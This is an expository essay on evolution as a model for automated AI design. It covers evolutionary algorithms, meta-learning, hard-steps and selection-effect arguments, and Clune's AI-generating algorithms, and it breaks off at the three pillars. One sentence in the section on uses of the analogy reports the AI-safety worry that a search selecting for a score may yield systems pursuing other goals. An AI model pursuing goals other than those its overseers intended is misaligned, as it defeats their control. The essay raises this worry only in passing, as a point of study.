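# Evolution as a Model for Automated AI Design

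## Natural selection and automated AI design as two search loops

Natural selection is a simple but wasteful process. Organisms vary at random, and most variations are useless or harmful, but a few spread because they help their carriers leave more offspring. Over nearly four billion years, this process produced human beings, who can learn a new word or the rules of a new game from a handful of examples. Some AI researchers infer that a computer program could also produce intelligence by searching automatically through designs for learning systems and keeping those that do well. No engineer would have planned the resulting AI part by part. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, a paper on algorithms that would themselves learn how to produce general AI, described this route as "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced intelligence on Earth.

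Other researchers accept the biology but reject the conclusion drawn from it about AI. Some hold that in AI, people do what evolution did in nature. Others think that such a search would require far too much computation, or that AI training differs from evolution in important ways. Knowing the steps of evolution and of automated AI design helps in judging between these views.

### Natural selection as a search

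David Fogel (1994), in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, names four processes that together make up evolution: reproduction, mutation, competition and selection. Organisms pass copies of their genes to their offspring. Copying is never perfect, so some offspring differ from their parents. Populations grow until they run short of food or space, and then the better-suited individuals leave more descendants than the rest. Their genes become more common, and the cycle starts again from the changed population. An editorial introduction to a reprint of David Fogel's paper compresses the cycle into one line:

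x[t + 1] = s(v(x[t]))

Here x[t] is the population at time t, v is random variation and s is selection.

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes evolution as a search through an enormous set of possible genetic sequences for organisms that can survive and reproduce. The search is odd by engineering standards because it runs on millions of species at once and its target keeps changing. A good design for a rabbit, for example, depends on the foxes, which are also evolving. Selection also acts on the whole organism rather than directly on its genes. Because a single gene can affect many traits and a single trait can depend on many genes, the effect of a given mutation is hard to predict. Very different genomes can also produce equivalent behaviour, which David Fogel compares with different computer programs that do the same job.

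### A basic evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search on the same pattern. Someone has to supply a way of writing down candidate solutions, and a fitness function, which is the rule that scores them. Mitchell's simple version then runs as follows:

1. Create a population of random candidates, each a string of ones and zeros.
2. Score every candidate with the fitness function.
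3. Pick two parents at random, with better odds for higher scores.
4. With some set probability, cut both parents at the same random point and swap the tails (crossover).
5. Flip each digit of the two offspring with a small probability, such as one in a thousand (mutation).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the offspring are as numerous as the old population, replace the old population with them, and return to step 2.

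David Fogel gives an example small enough to follow by hand, with a population of four strings. Each string represents a binary number, and its fitness is the square of that number.

| String | Number | Fitness | Share of total fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% |

Each string's share is its chance of becoming a parent in any one draw. Suppose the draws give 11000 and 10011, and the cut falls after the second digit. The offspring are 11011, or 27, with a fitness of 729, and 10000, or 16, with a fitness of 256. The first is fitter than every member of the old population. If mutation then flips its third digit, the result is 11111, or 31, the highest five-digit binary number. Neither the cut nor the flip depended on any knowledge of what makes a binary number large.

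The same randomness can lose good candidates. Over four draws, the string 11000 has about a one in fifteen chance of never being selected. A common remedy is to copy the current best candidate into the next generation unchanged. In a larger trial, David Fogel started with 100 random strings of 100 digits each and scored them by the number of ones they contained. The population moved rapidly to strings of all ones, although there are about 10^30 possible strings of that length. But this problem is easy because every extra one raises the score, so the search can keep improving without ever passing through a worse design.

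Eiben and Smith point out in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that observers assess biological fitness after the fact, by seeing which organisms reproduced. An evolutionary algorithm instead selects candidates using a score that someone defined beforehand. A programmer who wants to evolve intelligence therefore has to decide in advance how to measure it.

### A learner inside the search

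The strings above have a fixed value from the moment the algorithm creates them. An animal's genes, by contrast, build a brain that then learns. When the candidates in a search are learners, there are two loops. The outer loop changes the learner's design and keeps the designs that do well. The inner loop is the learning that one design does during its lifetime or training run. Researchers call the combination meta-learning because the outer loop produces a better learner.

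In most current AI, the inner loop is the training of a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings called weights. Training software feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, and calculates the gradient, which lists how much the error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The software then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. For a language model, the first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. Later stages turn the network into an assistant or an agent.

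Mutation is blind variation, because only survival after a change shows whether it helped. Software that follows a gradient uses informed variation, since the gradient predicts which small changes will help before the software makes them. Edits based on an engineer's hunch or a language model's suggestion are also informed, but less precisely.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses a popular method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, to show how the loops fit together. The outer loop chooses a set of starting weights, θ. For each task t, the inner loop takes one step down the gradient from that start:

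φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ)

L_t is the error on task t, ∇L_t(θ) is its gradient at the starting weights, and α sets the step size. The outer loop looks for the θ that minimizes the errors after the step, L_t(φ_t), across all tasks. A starting point that performs poorly on every task can still be the best choice if one learning step from it reduces the errors enough. According to the paper, evolution addresses this outer problem by tuning organisms to the environments they will meet. The outer loop need not be evolutionary, though, and in this method it normally follows a gradient too.

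Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, gives the biological example of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in one particular spot. The tendency to form them is innate, and so belongs to the outer loop, but each animal has to learn which cell goes with which spot in a given place. Wang counts three levels: evolution across generations, the learning of general skills over a lifetime, and quick adaptation within a task, as when someone who can already navigate cities looks for a restaurant in a new one. The number of loops depends partly on how one divides the process, and some disputes about AI depend on that choice.

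Nesting also takes a lot of computation. Every trial in the outer loop contains a full run of the inner loop, so testing 1,000 designs that each need a day of training takes 1,000 machine-days. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) identifies this as a common bottleneck and the reason many meta-learning methods use only tasks that can be learned from one or a few examples.

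### What corresponds to what

Writers differ in how they match the parts of the analogy. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, finds the lineage of AI mainly in research papers and software, where network architectures and training procedures persist and change. On this view, AI already has an outer loop, run by the people who write the papers.

*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) treats trying different settings for a training run as the outer loop. It treats the gradient steps inside the run as another evolutionary process, because each step tries a variant and the run keeps improvements. Its definition of evolution drops two requirements of biological evolution, that variation be random and that variants inherit from earlier ones, so it also covers a game-playing program that searches through possible moves and a single-celled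 paramecium that tries one direction after another until its way is clear. This definition seems too broad to help much with automated design, because blind mutation and gradient descent may both be variation and selection but can need very different numbers of trials to reach the same result.

| In nature | In automated AI design | Is the match disputed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genome | Source code of the learner, or its learning rule | Yes. Some would put the weights that pretraining produces here |
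| Random mutation | Edit by a random operator, an engineer or a language model | Yes. Informed edits may make the search a different kind of process |
| Lifetime learning | Training run | Yes. Pretraining may stand for a lifetime, for evolution or for neither |
| Number of surviving offspring | Score on the fitness function | Little, though someone has to set the score in advance |
| Population | Archive, a store of earlier designs from which the search picks parents | Little, though an archive can bring back an old design and an extinct lineage cannot return |
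| Natural habitat | Training environment, meaning the tasks and data | Only over how rich the environment has to be |

Even the simplest reading of the genome row, which matches the genome to source code, needs some care. A genome acts through a long process of growth that the environment influences, whereas Eiben and Smith observe that most evolutionary algorithms turn code into a candidate with a simple mathematical transformation. Hannun expects direct encodings, which specify every part of a design, to scale poorly as designs become more complex.

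### Turing, Fogel and Holland

The comparison is about as old as the computer. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing wrote of a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing* reproduces the passage. Turing (1950) then proposed to write a program that simulates a child's mind and to educate it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. His proposal already has the two loops, with education as the inner one.

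Turing hoped that the process would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random mutations, since someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. Both points are sensible, but they depend on intelligence in the outer loop, which natural selection did not need. Automating Turing's scheme therefore requires a substitute for the experimenter.

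Two other remarks in the same paper bear on how much each loop has to do. Turing hoped that a child's brain contains "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would leave the outer loop little to find. Turing also wrote that, roughly speaking, teaching by reward and punishment alone cannot give the pupil more information than the number of rewards and punishments.

Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, replaced the experimenter's judgement with a score. They proposed evolving finite-state machines as an approach to AI. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states and a fixed rule that determines its output and next state from its current state and input. Their book *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* followed in 1966. *Evolutionary Programming*, a set of course slides on the book, describes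 the basic experiment. The program kept the three best machines, made three mutated offspring from them, tested all six on predicting the next symbol in a sequence, and again kept the best three.

In one experiment, the sequence marked which whole numbers are prime. The evolved machine predicted it quite well with very few states, because primes become rarer as the numbers grow and a machine can score well by hardly ever predicting one. The researchers then lengthened the machines' recall and increased the reward for correctly predicting a rare event. Under the new scoring, the machines soon learned to reject multiples of two and three.

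John Holland, at the University of Michigan, had a more theoretical aim. According to Mitchell, he wanted to understand adaptation in nature and bring its mechanisms into computers. His 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* presented genetic algorithms, which include the six-step procedure above, as an abstraction of biological evolution. Holland thought that crossover contributed most to the search, by joining good "building blocks" from different parents. But biology alone does not show which of its features make the search work, and later experiments by Syswerda, which David Fogel reviews, cast doubt on Holland's view. A version of crossover that takes each digit from either parent at random, and so breaks up the blocks, generally found better solutions with less computation.

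### Four uses of the analogy

People who compare AI with evolution may be making any of four claims, and Clune's paper contains a version of each. The most modest is that AI is possible. If a process without foresight made human minds, a mind does not need a designer who understands it. This argument would hold even if almost every row of the table were wrong, although evolution may have produced human minds only by luck.

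Using the comparison to estimate how much computation automated AI design would need is much more demanding, because one has to count the computation that evolution used and also judge how much of it informed variation would save. Clune calls the computation that natural evolution required "unfathomable" and leaves open whether researchers can capture what drove evolution's success in a form that they have enough computation to run.

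Evolution can also serve as a template for AI design, with populations, changing environments and selection among learners. Hannun wants more research of this kind but warns against copying nature carelessly. Flight evolved four times, yet engineers did better by working from the principles of aeronautics. The wheel is easy to design but seems to have evolved only once, in the flagellum that bacteria use to swim. Hannun thinks human-like intelligence differs from both because it is hard to design directly and has evolved only once. These examples don't show whether it would be easier to design or to evolve.

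Finally, some people use the analogy to predict what automated design will produce. Clune expects an automatic search to yield a much wider range of minds than engineers would, some of them alien, because engineers can build only what they can imagine and understand. Writers on AI safety often draw a different lesson from human evolution. Selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, yet people want many other things and use contraception. A search that selects for a score might likewise produce systems that pursue something else. This second prediction relies heavily on the disputed rows of the table, because it depends on how much of a system's behaviour comes from selection among designs and how much from its own training.

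## Does human evolution show that AI can be built?

People who argue from human evolution to AI usually want to show that engineers will build human-level AI reasonably soon, not just that it is possible. It therefore matters whether the human mind was a fluke, because we could learn very little from a fluke about how hard human-level AI is to build.

### The argument in Moravec and Chalmers

Hans Moravec, a computer vision researcher at Stanford University, wrote an early version of the argument in 1976 and revised it two years later. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) treats evolution and engineering as much the same process. Both try large numbers of possibilities, keep the best, and combine successes from different lines of work. Both also face the same obstacle, that the number of possible arrangements rises exponentially with the number of parts.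 The remedy is to make small assemblies first and then join them, as evolution did when it went from proteins to cells to organs. Moravec concluded that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult.

Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had long shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people managed it only once they had powerful enough engines. Moravec thought AI similarly lacked computing power. He estimated that the computers of the time were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He hoped AI might match humans within another decade, which was much too early.

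John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, doubted Moravec's conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He thought existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. McCarthy also objected that some things people can design cannot evolve. This is a fair warning against copying animal brains merely because animals have them, but it does not undermine Moravec's main inference, which was that people can design what has already evolved.

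The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument into numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it roughly this form:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

By AI, Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. The things that might prevent it are disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate obstruction. Premise 2 is appealing because engineers have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked.

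Chalmers notes that someone could resist the argument by holding that evolution had help from a superior intelligence, relied on processes no machine can copy, had a history too complex to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Premise 2 then looks safer, but, as Chalmers acknowledges, anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject premise 1. That premise was originally a plain fact of natural history, but the added words also make it a claim about how likely evolution was to produce intelligence, and our own existence may not be good evidence about that.

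### Two versions with a shared premise

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took up this problem of luck. They began by separating two arguments that are easy to run together. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as a sign that engineers can make intelligence by some method or other:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
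3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about one particular method. It keeps premises 1 and 2 but then continues differently:

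3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the search that natural selection carried out.
4. Therefore, people will before long be able to produce human-level intelligence by running evolutionary algorithms.

Premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty moves from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this premise depends on optimism about human ingenuity, which needs support from evidence other than evolution. But too much optimism makes the argument unnecessary, because if engineers can solve problems that are extremely hard for blind search, it doesn't matter how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. The argument is therefore useful mainly to someone who trusts engineers to match blind search but isn't sure they can do much better.

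The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends mostly on its premise about computing speed. Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward repeat of evolution would be out of reach even after another century of hardware progress, unless the search became vastly more efficient. They did not think anyone could predict how large the efficiency gains would be.

Both arguments depend on premise 2. If it is false, an evolutionary algorithm might have to simulate the histories of a great many planets before one produced anything intelligent.

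### What every evolved observer would see

Premise 2 looks like common sense because evolution produced human intelligence on what seems to be an ordinary planet, which suggests that doing so isn't very hard. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

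In either case, every evolved civilization that looked into its past would find that evolution had produced it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. The probability that evolved observers find evolution in their ancestry is 1 under both hypotheses, so this finding doesn't help them choose.

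The objection does require enough planets. At odds of one in 10^1000, the observable universe would almost certainly contain no intelligent life, so the extreme hypothesis fits our existence only if the whole universe is enormously larger. In some cosmological theories, it is infinite. Odds of one in a trillion would raise the same problem for the argument in a much smaller universe.

### Ten rooms or a thousand rooms

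The objection assumes that observers should compare themselves only with other observers. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right, and Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to examine the two leading approaches.

God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in a separate room, and numbers the rooms from 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

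Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as though you were picked at random from all the observers in a group called the reference class. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since everyone in either case is in your position. Suppose you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails. Heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.

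Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your own existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails would create a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

| | Chance of heads before you know your room | Chance of heads once you know it is in the first ten |
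| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA added | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have learned they are in the first ten rooms, the room number is no evidence, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so the mere fact that it evolved here has no bearing on premise 2. The same holds for anything that intelligence requires, which might include nervous systems, complex cells or life itself. But if intelligence doesn't require a trait, the trait's presence on Earth is evidence of how common it is on planets with observers. For example, if you initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of those planets, its existence on Earth should make you think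 the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one.

Adding SIA changes the result completely, because Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Anyone who began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses should therefore favour Non-hard Intelligence by that factor. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^24, the odds would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^976.

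SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, however. If intelligence appeared quickly and reliably, most civilizations would arise on young planets, but ours arose about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. Advanced civilizations might also simulate enormous numbers of observers, so a few such civilizations could account for nearly all observers in our position. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though still nowhere near as rare as one in 10^1000.

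One objection to SIA is that it lets someone settle an empirical question almost without looking at the evidence. Someone who accepts SIA would reject Hard Intelligence before examining any fossils, and almost no fossil could change that conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom mention an even stranger consequence. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must, after applying SIA, be certain that we live in one. Defenders of SIA may accept this, and for them premise 2 is secure. Shulman and Bostrom don't decide whether SIA is correct. For readers who think its conclusion is too easily reached, they examine what the details of evolutionary history can show under SSA alone.

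### Octopuses, crows and elephants

We were bound to find that intelligence evolved once, in our own ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved twice. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, can therefore be evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, even if the selection effect is as strong as its proponents believe.

Shulman and Bostrom's best example is the octopus. Its last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses remember, signal to one another visually and use tools, and they have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do. Crows and ravens last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent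 a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

Moravec had already emphasized these animals in the 1970s, partly because their brains are built so differently from ours. The octopus brain forms a ring around the gullet. Birds do some of their most advanced learning with forebrain regions that mammals lack, and their cortex is small and fairly unimportant. These differences make it less likely that the animals inherited their abilities from an ancestor they share with us. Moravec also described an octopus faced with a lobster in a corked bowl. It probed the bowl, went back to its lair several times, and finally came out, gripped the bowl and the cork, and pulled.

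Human intelligence could have been hard to evolve for many reasons, and our overall confidence that it was hard is the sum of our confidence in each one. The main obstacle may have been evolving memory, flexible learning and tool use. Octopuses and crows suggest that it was not, at least for animals that already have nervous systems, so our overall confidence should fall.

How far it should fall is less clear. Shulman and Bostrom warn that an octopus may learn by methods that do not extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat any human player without being a step towards general intelligence. Convergence also can't show whether all the lineages shared some earlier luck. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, before the lineages split, and could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Eyes, for example, developed in many lineages and look very different, but they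 all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins and on some common regulatory genes that the last common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of that wormlike ancestor may have made large brains possible later.

Human-level intelligence also appears only once in the evolutionary record. This is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans have wiped out many species, all other hominids are gone, and we now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilizations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

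In slides hosted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman reduces the options to three. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the wormlike ancestor. It may instead require a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which we find in our past only because we would not exist without it. We cannot tell from the animals alone which is right.

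### The timing of hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events offer another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time evolution took to produce us is of the same order as the time the Sun can support life on Earth. He thought this was a sign that intelligence is rare.

Carter compared Earth's habitable period with the average time that intelligence would take to evolve if conditions stayed good indefinitely. If the average were much shorter than the habitable period, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If the two were about equal, that would be a coincidence, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that the average is much longer than the habitable period. Intelligence would then never evolve on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would evolve within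 the habitable period, often late.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), a paper on the origin of life, defends the assumption that unrelated timescales seldom match. As an example, it notes that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides (1.3%) have half-lives within a factor of ten of the Earth's orbital period. This supports Carter's point about coincidences, but it can't show that the history of life and the lifetime of the Sun are unrelated, which his critics dispute.

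Carter supposed that a few "hard steps" stood in the way of intelligence. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defined a hard step as an essential step that is against the odds within the time allowed. The mathematics is simple. Suppose that n such steps must happen in order, each with a small constant chance per year. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. Among the planets that finish within the habitable period H, the share that finish by time t is:

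(t/H)^n

The dates of the hard steps on a successful planet help show how many steps there were, but they reveal almost nothing about how hard the steps were, because the chances of the individual steps cancel out. If there are n hard steps and the habitable period has length H, the steps are evenly spaced on average, and the m-th occurs at mH/(n + 1). The average wait between the last step and the end of the habitable period is therefore about as long as the wait between two consecutive steps.

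Robin Hanson, an economist, illustrated this with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Suppose someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if all five open in time. Three of the locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a successful attempt, each of those three takes about a quarter of an hour or a little more, and you can't tell which is which. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock that takes a million years on average would look no different.

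Carter initially assumed that H was 10 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. More recent estimates put the end of habitability about a billion years from now, so H is nearer 5.5 billion years and humans appeared about 80% of the way through. That allows for more hard steps, but not very many. With seven, only about 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did, because 0.8^7 is about 0.21. With hundreds, intelligence should have appeared very near the end of the habitable period.

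Shulman and Bostrom conclude from this that a selection effect could not have sped up the whole evolution of the brain through hundreds or thousands of lucky accidents. Between a few hard steps, ordinary natural selection must have been enough to produce the progress in the record. They also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

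One hard step may be enough to spoil the argument, though. If the last hard step made a species capable of doing science, it would fall shortly before the first scientists on every planet that had any, whether the odds against it were ten to one or 10^1000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that the model can also miss dead ends. Suppose that nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, that whichever design comes first takes over, and that few designs can evolve into human-level brains. Most planets would then never produce such brains, but the evolutionary dates on those that did would look normal.

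Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect does not defeat the argument for AI. SIA strongly supports premise 2, while the support from SSA is mixed and perhaps moderate. The support from SSA depends a good deal on the assumption that engineers will mostly face the problems that evolution solved after nervous systems appeared. That seems reasonable for most of biology, since writing a program does not require reinventing the cell, but it is less certain for the neuron.

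### A history without hard steps

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it would then have appeared so late. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that earth scientists can give several reasons. For most of its history, the Earth could not have supported human beings.

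Oxygen is their main example. The highest permanent settlements suggest that humans need an atmosphere with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so it has been suitable for humans for roughly the last 9% of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals need less, but they probably still couldn't evolve until oxygen first built up in the atmosphere, more than 2 billion years after the Earth formed. On this account, each evolutionary step was likely once the environment allowed it, and the long delays came from slow environmental change.

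Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which suggests that eyes evolve easily. But the five most popular candidates for hard steps each seem to have happened only once: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animal multicellularity and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations for this apparent uniqueness that do not assume the steps were unlikely.

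Other instances may have died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae took in a bacterium that became their photosynthetic machinery. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar only 90–140 million years ago, though biologists had long treated the first event as unique. Just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have been able to tell.

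The first organisms to make an evolutionary innovation may also prevent it from happening again, by filling the available niche or changing the planet. Early life could not start today, for example, because photosynthesis has filled the air with oxygen. Similarly, Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among hominins or other primates, with our species driving the rest to extinction. They also find most of the relevant abilities in various other animals, including tool use, problem-solving and the passing on of learned behaviour.

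Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and say they have not refuted Carter. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to be likely. If most planets never build up oxygen, or do so too late, there are still hard steps, but they are geological. The alternative also does not fully remove Carter's coincidence, since it is not obvious why Earth's oxygen should take about as long to build up as the Sun allows for life. However, geological luck would not make AI harder to build, because engineers do not have to oxygenate a planet.

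Andrew Watson, an earth scientist at the University of Exeter, has defended a modified version of the hard-steps model. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet took a long time to change but treats this as a delay between hard steps. If D is the total delay, the average time of the last step becomes:

(nH + D)/(n + 1)

If the habitable period lasts 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80% of the way through it, the original model fits best with four hard steps. Adding a delay of 1.5 billion years reduces the number to between two and three. Watson suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells as the earlier steps, and counts the emergence of humans as the last.

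The last step, to a technological species, matters most for AI, and there is little evidence that it was hard. Watson sees no fundamental reason why such a species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. But if the average wait for one were a few hundred million years, a delay of that length would not be surprising, and the step would not be hard by Carter's definition. The evolution of photosynthesis and complex cells could be as improbable as Watson thinks without making intelligence any harder to engineer.

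*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay et al., 2026) defends the idea of hard steps on different grounds. It proposes two hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each involves a code that is useless without an interpreter and an interpreter that depends on the code. The two have to arise together, along with feedback that keeps them working, and a population that strays slightly from the narrow path to this arrangement may never reach it. The paper offers this as a conjecture, but symbolic language could be a hard step that separates humans from crows and octopuses, and evidence from convergent evolution cannot rule that out.

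Future telescopes may settle part of the dispute. Watson expects almost no planets to have oxygen-rich atmospheres of biological origin, whereas Mills and colleagues expect them to be common among Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding many would be strong evidence that photosynthesis was not a hard step. It would not settle whether the step to human intelligence was hard, and only signs of technology elsewhere would bear directly on that. Until then, we can reason from only one planet. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes the same point about the early appearance of life on Earth, which may be a selection effect and so may not show how easily life begins.

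### What successful AI changes

Much of this debate began when the feasibility of AI was in serious doubt. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Engineered systems now write software, prove difficult theorems and converse fluently on almost any subject. They are direct evidence that people can build machines with such abilities, whereas the evolution of octopuses is now very indirect evidence.

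AI progress is also relevant to the older question about evolution, and it avoids the same selection effect because humans would be here to ask the question whether or not their computers could prove theorems. The success of fairly general training methods is therefore evidence against one part of Hard Intelligence, namely the claim that workable algorithms are extremely rare.

It is much weaker evidence that blind evolution would find those algorithms, because engineers chose the designs and language models learn from a vast amount of human writing. If Prokopenko and colleagues are right that language was one of the great obstacles, these systems never had to overcome it, since people supplied the language.

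For this reason, premise 2 still matters to anyone who wants to produce intelligence by repeating evolution, or to estimate the resources needed. Earth's history is a fair guide to the size of the search only if planets like ours usually produce minds like ours. If only one in a million does, a blind search would have to run through about a million such histories, on average, to find one.

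## The case for letting an outer loop design the AI

Clune proposes to work out what made natural selection so productive, build that into a program that needs much less computation than rerunning the history of life, and let the program find the design of a general AI. He calls this kind of program an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. His case for it rests partly on evolution, and partly on doubts about the usual way of building AI and a pattern in the history of machine learning.

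### The manual path

In 2019, Clune thought nearly all AI researchers were on what he called the manual path, discovering the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. A typical paper introduced a new type of network layer, a form of memory, or a way of making an agent explore. Clune lists more than fifty such blocks and calls the list "very partial". Nobody knew how many more there were, or which version of each was the right one.

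Someone would then have to put all the blocks together. Clune considered this job daunting and noted that researchers seldom mentioned it. A block that works well with some blocks may fail with others, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. If the finished machine performs badly, its builders have to find the fault among dozens or hundreds of interacting parts, most of which they don't fully understand. The notable attempts up to then had combined roughly six to thirteen blocks. Academia also rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, whereas this job might need something like the Apollo program.

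Clune instead proposes learning as much of the AI system as possible automatically, and he bases his argument on the history of the field. Researchers often begin by programming a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some components and let an algorithm learn how to use them. Once they have enough data and computing power, they let the algorithm learn the entire system. The learned system often performs better and is easier to apply to new problems.

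Computer vision is the clearest example. Hand-coded vision programs worked poorly for decades. Researchers then designed features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and trained software to recognize objects from them. From about 2012, neural networks learned their own features and overtook the hand-designed ones. Clune argued that the same change had begun in the design of the networks themselves. In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used an automatic search to find an image-recognition network that beat the best human designs (Heaven, 2021, *Getting AI to create itself*). Clune expected the design of learning algorithms to be automated next.

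This record is good evidence that learned features beat hand-made ones, but weaker evidence that the same holds for whole designs. The networks that succeeded in 2012 learned their features, but people had chosen their structure and training method. Heaven notes that even the search at Google rearranged pieces that researchers had already tried and tested. A search over designs may also have to train a whole network to get each score. The trend may well continue, but each step is likely to need much more computation than the one before.

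### The three pillars

An AI-GA would automate three kinds of work, which Clune calls pillars: designing the architecture, inventing the learning algorithm, and creating the environments in which the AI learns.

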